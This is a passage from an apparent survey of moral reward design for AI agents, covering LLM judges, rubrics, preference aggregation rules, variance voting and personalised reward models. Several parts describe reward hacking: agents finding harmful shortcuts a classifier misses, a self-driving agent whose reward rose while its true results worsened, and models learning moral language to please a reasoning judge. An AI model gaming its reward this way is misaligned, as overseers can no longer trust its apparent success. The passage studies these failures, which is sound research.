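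A designer can also write a rubric, a list of criteria with points, for each prompt. For the teenager's question, a rubric might give 3 points for responding to her distress, 2 for saying where she can get help tonight and −5 for stating the dose. For the nurse's, it might give 3 for the correct figure, 1 for a warning about liver disease and −2 for refusing. A language model then checks the reply against each line. These checks are much easier than deciding whether a reply is ethical, and a critic can find the line that produced a bad score. But the designer is again setting numbers by hand, now for every prompt, and a reply gets no points for a kindness the rubric's writer did not think of.

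Written principles need less foresight than rubrics. "Do not give people information they are likely to use to hurt themselves" covers the nurse, the teenager and many cases that nobody has written a rubric for. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model uses written principles to criticise and guide its own outputs. A related method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human raters with a model. Tennant and colleagues class training on written principles as another hybrid approach. Following a principle still takes a lot of discretion. The one above doesn't define "likely", so two models could follow it faithfully and treat the same worried parent differently. A developer can reduce this discretion by adding examples and exceptions, but they make the principle more like a rubric.

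### A language model as another agent's judge

If a language model can apply a principle to its own replies, it can also score another agent's actions. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) take an agent that has already learned its task and train it further with a moral reward from a language model, GPT-4o-mini. The model rates the available actions five times, once each from the standpoint of consequences, duty, virtue, care and social justice. An algorithm merges the five sets of ratings into one probability per action, which becomes the agent's additional reward. Because the ratings come from the language model, nobody has to write a new moral reward for each task.

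Their merging method comes from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors. It gives less weight to a source that conflicts with the others, then applies Dempster's rule, which multiplies the sources' beliefs and rescales them. Suppose two sources each assign 0.8 to waiting for the bridge to clear and 0.2 to pushing past. Averaging them leaves waiting at 0.8. Dempster's rule raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, because two independent sensors that agree are better evidence than one.

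The five ethical standpoints are not independent, because they all come from one language model. If the model is wrong about who is on the bridge, all five ratings will share the error, and the rule for merging them will make the agent more certain of it. Dubey and colleagues report that this rule gives a more consistent reward than other ways of merging the ratings, but a consistent reward can still be wrong.

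Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, had a judge score the reasons an agent gave for its choices. The agents were three language models that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that copies the player's last move. Their reward was

R = R_game + 0.5·R_reasoning

A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supplied R_reasoning. It rated each explanation from 0 to 4 on whether it followed a duty-based ethic, how good the reasoning was, whether the reasoning supported the action and whether the agent seemed to be gaming the score. Other copies trained on a formula that rewarded moral actions, as in Tennant and colleagues' work. Singh then gave every agent 30 short stories with four possible actions each and scored the harm, deceit and unfairness of its choices. Lower scores are better:

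| Model | No training | Formula reward | Judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.050 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.086 | 0.065 | 0.072 |

Singh concludes that rewarding the reasoning gives the most ethical behaviour at larger scales. The table supports this for one model, where rewarding the reasoning scored 0.003 higher than a formula that needs almost no computation. The test used 30 stories, too few for any of these gaps to mean much. Both moral rewards also lowered the largest model's accuracy on 200 simple questions about right and wrong, from 78.0 to 66.5 per cent. The clearest benefit of moral training was that it made that model much harder to lead astray by assigning it an unscrupulous persona. Training on random rewards did not have this effect.

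The prisoner's dilemma hardly needs a language model as judge, because a formula can already detect a betrayal. The case for using one is stronger in scenes like those in the text games, where no formula is available. *MoralReason* used an approach between the two, with a reward that checked the agent's decision and searched its reasoning for keywords. The paper acknowledges that keywords may miss moral nuance and suggests replacing them with learned evaluators.

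Keeping the judge separate from the agent can also remove an incentive for moral lapses, if the judge receives no share of the payoff. The lapses in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* occurred even though the prompts made clear that cooperating was the better conduct.

### The same act in different words

A reward should change with the situation but not with the wording used to describe it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether language models' moral judgments stay the same when only the wording changes, using 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One language model rewrote each story in 11 ways that preserved the conflict, and four others from 2024 and 2025 decided who was at fault.

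Small edits to a story, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts. That is close to the variation without any edits, since the models gave a different verdict on 4 to 13 per cent of stories when asked again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent. The form of the question mattered even more. When the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, the verdicts matched only 67.6 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement is over fine distinctions, since there were five possible verdicts, including "everyone is at fault" and "no one is". When two people sorted free-form answers into the same categories, they agreed on 66.1 per cent of them.

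Such instability can undo a moral reward even if the errors are random. Suppose a language model scores the agent's conduct on the walk to work, and on 24 per cent of walks it confuses throwing the garbage at the passer-by with using the bin. Throwing then has an average moral return of −7.6 instead of −10, and using the bin has −2.4 instead of 0. The gap shrinks from 10 to 5.2, so the weight w must exceed 0.77, not 0.4, to offset the 4 points of task return that throwing gains. An agent with w = 0.5 would go back to throwing garbage at people, even though its task and its designer's values had not changed.

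In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked whether models can at least stick to one ethical theory. They gave three small open models three versions of each scenario, translated the answers into logical statements and looked for contradictions between pairs of answers within the same theory. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78 per cent, depending on the theory and the scenario.

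That maximum is alarming, but Nokhiz and colleagues deliberately varied the moral tension slightly between versions, as well as the style, so a good judge might answer them differently. The studies of queue-jumping found that people's verdicts depend on such details. A test of consistency therefore needs an independent check that the changes are morally irrelevant. In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that all of them kept the original conflict.

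Older moral classifiers were worse. Lubbers (2023), in *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, found that adding a full stop could reverse one classifier's verdict, and that no phrasing led it to classify killing a troll as immoral. An alternative that scored each word separately rated "Killing is bad" as immoral because it contained "killing".

### Whose morality the judge applies

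A language model needs some standard to judge by, and the standards in these experiments come from a small part of the world. *MoralReason* describes its three theories as classical Western frameworks. Dubey and colleagues offer five standpoints, but the thinkers they name as sources are all Western (Mill, Kant, Aristotle, Gilligan and Rawls). None of the five standpoints represents, say, Confucian duties to parents. In Jiminy Cricket, graduate and undergraduate students decided what to label, although Hendrycks and colleagues say that norms differ across cultures and discourage using the labels in a deployed system.

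Verdicts based on a narrow list of sources are not necessarily skewed. People in 90 societies largely agreed about which everyday behaviours were worse, so a model trained on Western sources might correctly judge behaviour such as laughing in a library. It is more likely to be wrong about sacrifices whose acceptability varies by country, as in the trolley problems. Naming the country in the prompt helps only if the model has learned what people there think. A designer could check this by comparing the model's verdicts with local people's answers to the same questions before using the verdicts as a reward.

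### Finding what the judge misses

As with other learned rewards, an agent in training will settle on actions that the judge overrates. Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers detect 89.6 per cent of violations on average, so they miss about one in ten. If the misses are independent, an agent that tries 20 different harmful shortcuts has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one that the classifier misses. If that shortcut earns more reward than the alternatives, the agent will use it every time. Steering avoids part of this problem because the classifier is applied only after the agent has finished learning, so the agent does not learn to get past it.

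Something similar happened to Mbrice and colleagues' self-driving agent. At some point in training, the learned reward levelled off near its maximum while the agent's results by the researchers' own utilitarian measure kept getting worse, so the agent would have looked successful to someone watching only the reward.

Singh describes further ways that judges can fail when they read an agent's reasoning. The agent may learn to write longer or more cautious explanations, or to name ethical theories, without choosing differently. It may also drift towards the judge's moral opinions and away from people's, and nobody would notice, because Singh did not compare the judge's scores with human judgements. Singh suspects that small models trained this way learn moral language instead of moral conduct, because the judge's scores for a model with 2 billion parameters hardly varied. The suspicion is reasonable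 but needs better support, since a nearly constant reward can hardly teach a model moral language either.

Some of these problems have partial remedies. An agent that writes the account the judge reads can influence the verdict through its wording, so the designer should take the account from another source, just as the hospital's record of the call is safer to rely on than a light that the vehicle can switch on. A designer could also question the judge several times about each case and pass split decisions to a person. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the stories on which a model disagreed with itself were also the ones where rewriting was most likely to change its verdict. The questions should vary in wording, because GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always gave the same verdict when asked the same thing twice.

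A judge that is wrong however the case is worded will still pass this check, and only a comparison with people will expose it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests of moral competence focus on whether a model's verdicts match people's. A judge that admits the hospital vehicle to the park because it has a hospital's name on the side would agree with people about every ambulance run, but it would also wrongly admit a hospital vehicle carrying linen.

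## How should the preferences of people who disagree be combined?

A designer who checks a judge's verdicts against people's verdicts has to decide what to do when the people disagree. Suppose an agent sets the night temperature for a block of flats with a single boiler. It can keep the building warm (22°C), mild (19°C) or cool (16°C). Sixty per cent of the residents rank warm first, mild second and cool last. The other 40 per cent rank mild first, cool second and warm last.

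Warm would beat either of the other options in a straight vote, by 60 per cent to 40. But the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each last place, chooses mild:

| Option | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.6 × 2 | 0.4 × 0 | 1.2 |
| Mild | 0.6 × 1 | 0.4 × 2 | 1.4 |
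| Cool | 0.6 × 0 | 0.4 × 1 | 0.4 |

Mild is a defensible choice, because nobody ranks it last and 40 per cent rank warm last. More oddly, the result depends on cool, which has no chance of winning. If cool were not an option because the boiler could not run at 16°C, warm would win.

### Reward models as elections

A developer who trained a reward model on these residents' choices would be running a Borda count, probably without knowing it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to many raters' pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count.

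In the simplest version, training adjusts the rewards until the formula predicts the same number of wins for each option as in the data. Warm beats mild and cool in 60 per cent of comparisons each, for a total of 1.2. Mild beats warm in 40 per cent and cool in 100 per cent, for a total of 1.4. These totals are the same as the Borda points. The fitted reward for mild is about 0.3 higher than the reward for warm, so the model predicts that 58 per cent of residents prefer mild to warm, when only 40 per cent do.

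The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of options is compared equally often, and that the reward function can assign any number to any option. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, but the theorem still describes the goal of training.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. In their main illustration, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80 per cent of students lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant and 20 per cent gain 20 units, mentioning it adds 3.2 units per student on average,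 but 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving it out.

A comparison records which reply someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm using only such data, however much is collected, can always rank the options correctly by average benefit. An algorithm can do so in favourable cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Ignoring strength also has an advantage, since a system that weighted preferences by strength could end up serving whoever held the most extreme views.

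Borda counts also give people a reason to lie. If the 60 per cent who want a warm building claim to rank mild last, mild drops to 0.8 points and warm wins with 1.2. If the other residents expect this and claim to rank cool first, cool gets 1.4 points and wins, although every resident prefers mild to cool.

### Learning a spread of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model learns an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each option, and predicts choices with

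P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. A wide spread suggests that the option's score depends on something missing from the data.

They tested the method on a public set of comparisons between chatbot replies. Raters were instructed to choose the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward models did not receive these instructions, which were therefore hidden context. The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, and counted how often each model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

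| Comparisons used in training | Score used | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Average of the spread | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Bottom 1% of the spread | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each reply by the low end of its spread of scores. Using the average of the spread did worse than learning a single score. Suppose a harmful reply's scores have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while a safe reply's scores have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful reply has the higher average, but the lowest 1 per cent of its scores fall below about −3.7, compared with about −0.7 for the safe reply.

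The same caution would probably hurt the low-income students. Most raters prefer something else to information about the grant, but a few value it highly, so its scores would have a low average and a wide spread. Judging it by the low end would push it down further. In such cases the spread is more useful as a warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that designers review contested replies personally, and a designer who did so might decide to ask students about their family's income.

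### A million voters and one set of weights

A system can also learn each person's preferences separately and combine them afterwards. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) did this with data from Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. The data contained 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

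Noothigattu and colleagues described each outcome with 23 features, including the number of people, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. Their algorithm fitted a set of weights to each person's answers and averaged the weights over everybody. In a crash, the car would choose the outcome with the highest score under the average weights. Suppose one person's weights give 4 points for sparing a child and 1 for sparing an adult, and another person's give 1 point for each. The averages are 2.5 and 1, so the car would spare one child over two adults, but three adults over one child. They intended this method only for dilemmas that the car could not avoid and the law did not settle.

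They also proved that, under their statistical model, the option with the highest average score is an acceptable winner under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up someone's ranking. These rules include the Borda count and most other common ones, so the choice between them seems not to matter under the model. It does matter in the block of flats, where a rule based on majority votes picks warm and the Borda count picks mild. The proof does not cover this case because it applies to the averaged model, which represents all disagreement as random variation around one set of weights, while the residents form two groups with different rankings.

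Averaging nevertheless reduced accuracy only slightly on the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test dilemmas with two options each, the averaged weights picked the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time, and with ten options they did so 95.1 per cent of the time. These figures do not show how well the individual models matched the people they represented. In simulations with 20 voters, the system found the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time after 30 answers per voter and 92.4 per cent after 100, but real visitors gave far fewer answers. Noothigattu and colleagues point to later work that addresses this shortage by assuming everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers also help to fit the other models. They expect much of the noise from careless or poorly informed visitors to cancel out when the models are combined.

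Cancelling noise does not protect minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed the same averaging method for a population with just two groups, each of which agrees internally. In their model, a minority that makes up 30 per cent of the population wins less than 30 per cent of disputes, and its share falls as the groups grow further apart:

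| Share of all choices on which the groups disagree | Share of disputes the 30% minority wins |
|---|---|
| One in six | 30% (just under) |
| Half | 26% |
| Five in six | 13% |

The majority can do even better by misreporting its weights. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the groups settle on fixed reports that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute. Real groups are less uniform and coordinated, but a driverless car's rules would affect insurers, carmakers and pedestrians' groups, which could all organise their members' answers.

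### Theories without a common scale

Some researchers combine ethical theories instead of individual people's preferences. Each theory gets a moral credence, a weight that represents either confidence in the theory or the share of people who hold it. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Ecoffet and Lehman built agents that act on several theories at once and tested them on versions of the trolley problem.

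In one version, the trolley is heading for five people. The agent can push a large man in front of it, switch it to a track with two people on it, or do nothing. The utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing someone as especially bad.

The simplest way to combine the theories is to multiply each theory's score by its credence and add the results, which philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness. The table uses equal credences of 0.5. Its last two columns were calculated for this illustration. The last column assumes that the number of people in the trolley's path is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10 in each episode.

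| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Weighted sum | Weighted sum, deontological scores × 10 | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −2.5 | −20.5 | −0.32 |
| Switch tracks | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −6 | 0.34 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.02 |

The weighted sum favours switching tracks, but it favours doing nothing if the designer multiplies all the deontological scores by ten. This doesn't change the theory's preferences, because −40, −10 and 0 have the same order and relative gaps as −4, −1 and 0. No fact about morality determines how many points of broken duty equal one injured person, so the designer chooses the winning action by choosing the scale. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same sensitivity in a simpler trolley problem when they changed the deontological penalty from −1 to −10.

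Their best answer to this is variance voting, which puts the theories on a common scale before adding them:

vote for action a = Σ C_i · (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i

C_i is the credence in theory i, and Q_i is the action's Q-value under that theory. The formula subtracts μ_i, the theory's average Q-value over the available actions, from Q_i and divides the result by σ_i, which measures how much the theory's Q-values typically differ between actions. Multiplying a theory's Q-values by ten multiplies both this difference and σ_i by ten, so the votes do not change. In the example, the agent switches tracks at either scale.

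Ecoffet and Lehman also tried Nash voting, in which a separate agent represents each theory and spends a limited budget of votes. When there was only one decision, each agent spent its whole budget on its favourite option. The option favoured under the theory with the higher credence therefore always won, and the compromise of switching tracks almost never did.

A weakness of variance voting is that an action no sensible agent would choose can change which of the other actions wins. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to a trolley problem, with a score of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Its presence often changed the agent's choice from switching tracks to doing nothing, because it increased σ for utilitarianism more than for deontology, which shrank the utilitarian votes on the other actions. Ecoffet and Lehman connect this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, according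 to which no deterministic voting rule can respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options and also avoid making one voter a dictator.

Dividing by σ also means that if the actions an agent normally chooses between differ only trivially under one theory, that theory's votes become as large as those of a theory under which the choices are matters of life and death. Variance voting therefore replaces the designer's choice of scale with an assumption that the agent's typical decisions matter equally under every theory. This is still a moral assumption, though it is at least explicit and the same for all theories.

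### Credences that change with the situation

Ecoffet and Lehman hold the credences fixed when the agent acts. Szabo and Modgil argue that the credences should change with the context, because people usually state their moral views about simplified cases. Someone who favours utilitarianism in a trolley problem, where the outcomes are certain, might trust it less in a machine that has to guess the outcomes.

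Their example is the small firefighting robot that must choose between insulin in the left room and an unconscious patient in the right one. It starts with credences of 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. To decide about the insulin by utilitarian reasoning, it has to forecast how long a blockade will last, and it has too little computing power to do this well. Szabo and Modgil therefore give utilitarianism a reliability of 0.1 for the left room. Deontology, whose rule is to go where somebody is in immediate danger, gets 1. They multiply each credence by its reliability and rescale the results to add up to 1:

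- Utilitarianism: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and 0.06 / 0.46 ≈ 0.13
- Deontology: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and 0.4 / 0.46 ≈ 0.87

The robot can reliably predict that going right will save the patient, so the credences for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Szabo and Modgil also consider a more cautious rule that takes the smaller of the credence and the reliability instead of multiplying them. This rule gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the left room.

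The adjustment does not change the robot's decision with these scores. Utilitarianism gives the left room 1 and the right room 0, while deontology gives them 0 and 3. With the original credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, the left room's total is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the right room's is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot would have gone to the patient in the right room anyway.

In their modified example, the robot has even less computing power. The theories are act utilitarianism, which calculates the consequences of each act, and two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences. The two-level theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, but no rule about insulin. Every evaluation that needs a forecast gets a reliability of 0.1, so only the two-level theory's evaluation of the right room gets 1. The initial credences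 are again 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Credence, left room | Score, left room | Credence, right room | Score, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories score the left room higher, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3, but the robot goes right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the combined ranking does too.

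Szabo and Modgil prove that the violation can occur whenever the method of combining theories is responsive enough and the context can shift the credences far enough. In this example, the two-level theory gives the right room 3, while act utilitarianism gives the left room only 1. The right room therefore wins if the context puts enough of its weight on the two-level theory and enough of the left room's weight on act utilitarianism. Both of their adjustment rules allow this.

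### Is it acceptable to overrule every theory?

Szabo and Modgil defend the result by comparing it with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They cite admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women had higher admission rates than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall. For example, an easy department might admit 90 per cent of women and 80 per cent of men, while a hard one admits 20 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men. If 80 per cent of women apply to the hard department and 80 per cent of men to the easy one, the university admits 34 per cent of women and 66 per cent of men.

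The robot's theories correspond to the departments, and its credences correspond to the shares of applicants. The left room does better under each theory, but more of its weight is on the theory under which both rooms score low. The comparison with Berkeley explains the arithmetic well but supports the robot's choice poorly. At Berkeley, the departmental figures were the better guide to whether departments favoured men, and the combined figure was misleading. By the same reasoning, the robot should rely on the comparison within each theory and go left.

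The result also depends on where each theory's scale starts. Suppose the designer subtracts 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, so that the left room gets 1 and the right room 0. The left room still scores 1 point higher under that theory, but its total is now 1 and the right room's is 0, so the robot goes left. With fixed credences, moving a scale's starting point never changes the choice. If credences differ between actions, the designer therefore has to make a second arbitrary decision, in addition to the one about scale that Ecoffet and Lehman identified.

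The robot's choice is still partly justified, because both theories rank the left room higher on the basis of the same unreliable forecast, and agreement based on a shared mistake is a weak reason to go left. But if that is the reason to go right, the designer should correct the scores for the forecast instead of changing the credences. Suppose there is only a 40 per cent chance that the blockade will last. If it ends, the left room is worth −1 under act utilitarianism and 0 under the two-level theory. The left room's expected scores are then −0.2 and 1.6, compared with 0 and 3 for the right room. Both theories now rank the right room higher, so the robot can save the patient without going against either of them.

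A small robot might be unable to estimate that probability. But its designer already has to choose the reliability of 0.1 in advance, and could just as well choose a cautious probability for the forecast.

Context can change credences without causing violations of the weak Pareto principle, as long as the change is the same for every action. If every theory scores the left room higher, its weighted score will also be higher whenever both rooms use the same weights. With credences of 0.13 and 0.87, for example, the left room wins by 3.61 to 2.61. This kind of adjustment would suit some other factors that Szabo and Modgil discuss, such as novelty. An ambulance at the gate of a park that bans vehicles is a reason to trust the rulebook less, whether the driver goes in or stays out. Violating the weak Pareto principle is therefore a sign that the designer has put uncertainty about facts in the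 wrong place. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that their two adjustment rules describe how people reason or how agents ought to.

### Reward models that overrule everyone

Ordinary reward models can also go against a unanimous preference even when the context stays the same. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The Borda count never does this, because an option that everyone ranks above another always gets more points. The failure comes from limits on what the reward function can express.

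Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the cause with an example that needs only one rater, who values safety twice as much as helpfulness. Reply A is far more helpful than reply B and equally safe. Reply C is slightly less helpful than B and slightly safer, so she ranks the replies A, C, B. If the reward's weights have a fixed total size, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on helpfulness, because two of the three comparisons involve a big difference in helpfulness. The fitted reward then ranks B above C. Conflicting answers from several raters keep the weights small in much the same way, even if the designer sets no limit.

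Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible rewards, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width, can still go against unanimous preferences. They also show that, under some further assumptions, a weighted sum respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every kind of difference between replies evenly and the differences are equally large, though it can still go against a majority. Real data are much less even than this, but a developer could collect extra comparisons of the rare kinds.

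Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, leave the data unchanged and add a penalty during fitting for each unanimous or majority preference that the reward violates. On a real dataset that recorded each rater's answers separately, this led to 16.12 per cent fewer violations than ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting.

### A reward for each person

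If the residents had separate boilers, nobody would need to combine their preferences. Much recent work on language models similarly avoids combining everyone's preferences, since a chatbot can give different people different replies. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that train a separate reward model for each segment of the population and others that fit a reward to each user.

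A new user provides too few answers to train a whole model. Most personalised methods therefore learn a small set of reward components from everybody's data, and then estimate how much each user cares about each component:

R_user = w₁·R₁ + w₂·R₂ + … + w_k·R_k

This resembles learning a driver's value system as weights on shared values, except that nobody has to name the components. If there are three components, a few answers may be enough to roughly estimate a user's weights. But the algorithm can learn a component only if people differ in ways that reveal it. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) examines when users are diverse enough for this. If every student in the admissions chatbot's data came from a rich family, no component would capture the need for financial aid, and a low-income student who joined later could not get a suitable reward however many questions she answered.

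Even with good components, a student who has not yet answered anything will probably get replies suited to the average user, who does not want to hear about the Pell Grant, so she may never learn that she could ask about it. Asking about her circumstances at the start would help more than waiting to learn from her choices. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system in which a language model talks with users to help them work out what they value, then turns their answers into an individual reward. Szabo and Modgil imagine something similar for a holiday planner. The assistant reminds its user, Sally, that she usually picks good-value hotels. She replies that the carbon footprint matters more this time because she will hardly be in the hotel, and the assistant stores her reason for later trips.

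Personalisation does not yet work well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge replies by an individual user's preferences, reports that the leading models performed poorly.

A developer may also want to represent disagreement without knowing who gave which answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward with a small set of weighted reward functions. For each pair of replies, the weighted share of functions that favour a reply should match the share of people who do. In the block of flats, two functions are enough to reproduce every vote exactly, which no single Bradley–Terry reward can do. One ranks the options warm, mild, cool and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them mild, cool, warm and has a weight of 0.4.

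The building still has only one boiler, however, and a car about to crash can go only one way. For shared outcomes like these, somebody has to choose a rule for combining the rewards, however accurately the system has learned them. One option is to pick a reward function at random each night, so that the building is warm on about 60 per cent of nights and mild on the rest. This gives each group its proportional share and gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. Random selection is reasonable for heating but dangerous for irreversible decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that if a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent favours a catastrophic action, an agent that draws a theory at random for each decision will eventually take that action. Over 1,000 such decisions, the probability that it does so at least once is 63 per cent.

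Another option is to maximise the reward of the worst-off group, as the MaxMin-RLHF method does. The agent would probably keep the building mild, since each of the other settings is some group's last choice. But to identify the worst-off group, the designer must compare one group's discomfort in a cool building with another's in a warm one, and the residents' rankings provide no common scale for that.

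## Are human preferences a sound standard for moral reward?

Any rule for combining the residents' preferences assumes that those preferences deserve to count. Suppose the boiler can cut off the heating to a single flat, and nine of the ten residents want it to cut off the tenth, who practises the trumpet. Each of the nine would gain 1 unit of satisfaction and the trumpeter would lose 5, so the total would rise by 4. An agent that maximises total satisfaction would cut off his heating, and so would an agent that follows the majority. A rule that favours the worst-off would keep him warm. But we would choose that rule because cutting off a neighbour's heating is unfair, and counting the residents' preferences cannot establish that.

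### What a preference is evidence of

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. In their view, people form preferences from values and reasons, and the reasons can be bad. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, explains how to pursue a set of preferences consistently but not which preferences to have. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Someone who has lived in a cold flat for years may rate 16°C as comfortable, and an agent that relies on that rating will keep the flat cold.

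Their alternative is to hold each system to norms that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should act as a good assistant would, which includes admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, leaving hard personal choices to the user and refusing to harm others. By the same reasoning, an agent that runs a building's heating should act like a decent caretaker, who would not leave a tenant freezing to please the neighbours.

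Tan and colleagues think that much existing training on "preferences" already treats raters' answers as evidence about a standard. Developers usually ask raters which chatbot reply is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would like to receive. Treating answers this way affects whom developers should ask and what they should ask them. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a language model that generates copyrighted stories. This is good evidence about enjoyment, but it doesn't settle whether the model would treat authors fairly, so a developer might give copyright holders a veto. For harmful language, Tan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people it would hurt, who also tend to know more about the harm.

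The best defence of preferences is that somebody still has to choose the norms. Tan and colleagues want the people concerned to negotiate them, and those people will argue for the norms they prefer. Where real negotiation is impractical, Tan and colleagues would accept norms that people would agree to if asked, which leaves the designer to guess what they would have said. Vishwanath and Slavkovik argue that human consensus is not enough, because it depends on whom the developer includes and goes out of date as values change, but they accept that philosophers have no agreed moral theory to replace it.

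The objection therefore holds against using preferences as the goal of a moral reward, but not against using them as evidence. A designer who ignored preferences would have only their own opinion to go on. Tan and colleagues also accept rewards fitted to preferences for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost and a limited system can do little damage.

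### The same question ten times

Evidence is more useful if it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether moral preferences are stable by asking people online which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six pairs in every session, three intended to be easy and three hard, and varied the layout so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

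They measured stability as the share of times that a person chose the patient they chose more often. Someone who picked the same patient 17 times out of 20 would score 85 per cent. Nobody can score below 50 per cent, and a person who tossed a coin 20 times would average about 59. The larger of the two experiments, with 52 participants in the analysis, gave these results:

| Pair of patients | Share of answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
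|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
| First hard pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second hard pair | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third hard pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In the second hard pair, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. The other would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards.

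A person with a stability of 86 per cent who answers the same question twice has a 24 per cent chance of giving two different answers. Only 5 of the 52 participants answered consistently on all six pairs. Stability was higher in the smaller experiment, which had 19 participants and simpler descriptions, at 89.7 to 95.3 per cent on the pairs meant to be hard.

Participants do not seem to have changed their answers out of haste. On the second hard pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature. A person's answers tended to vary more when the two patients were closer by that person's own weights.

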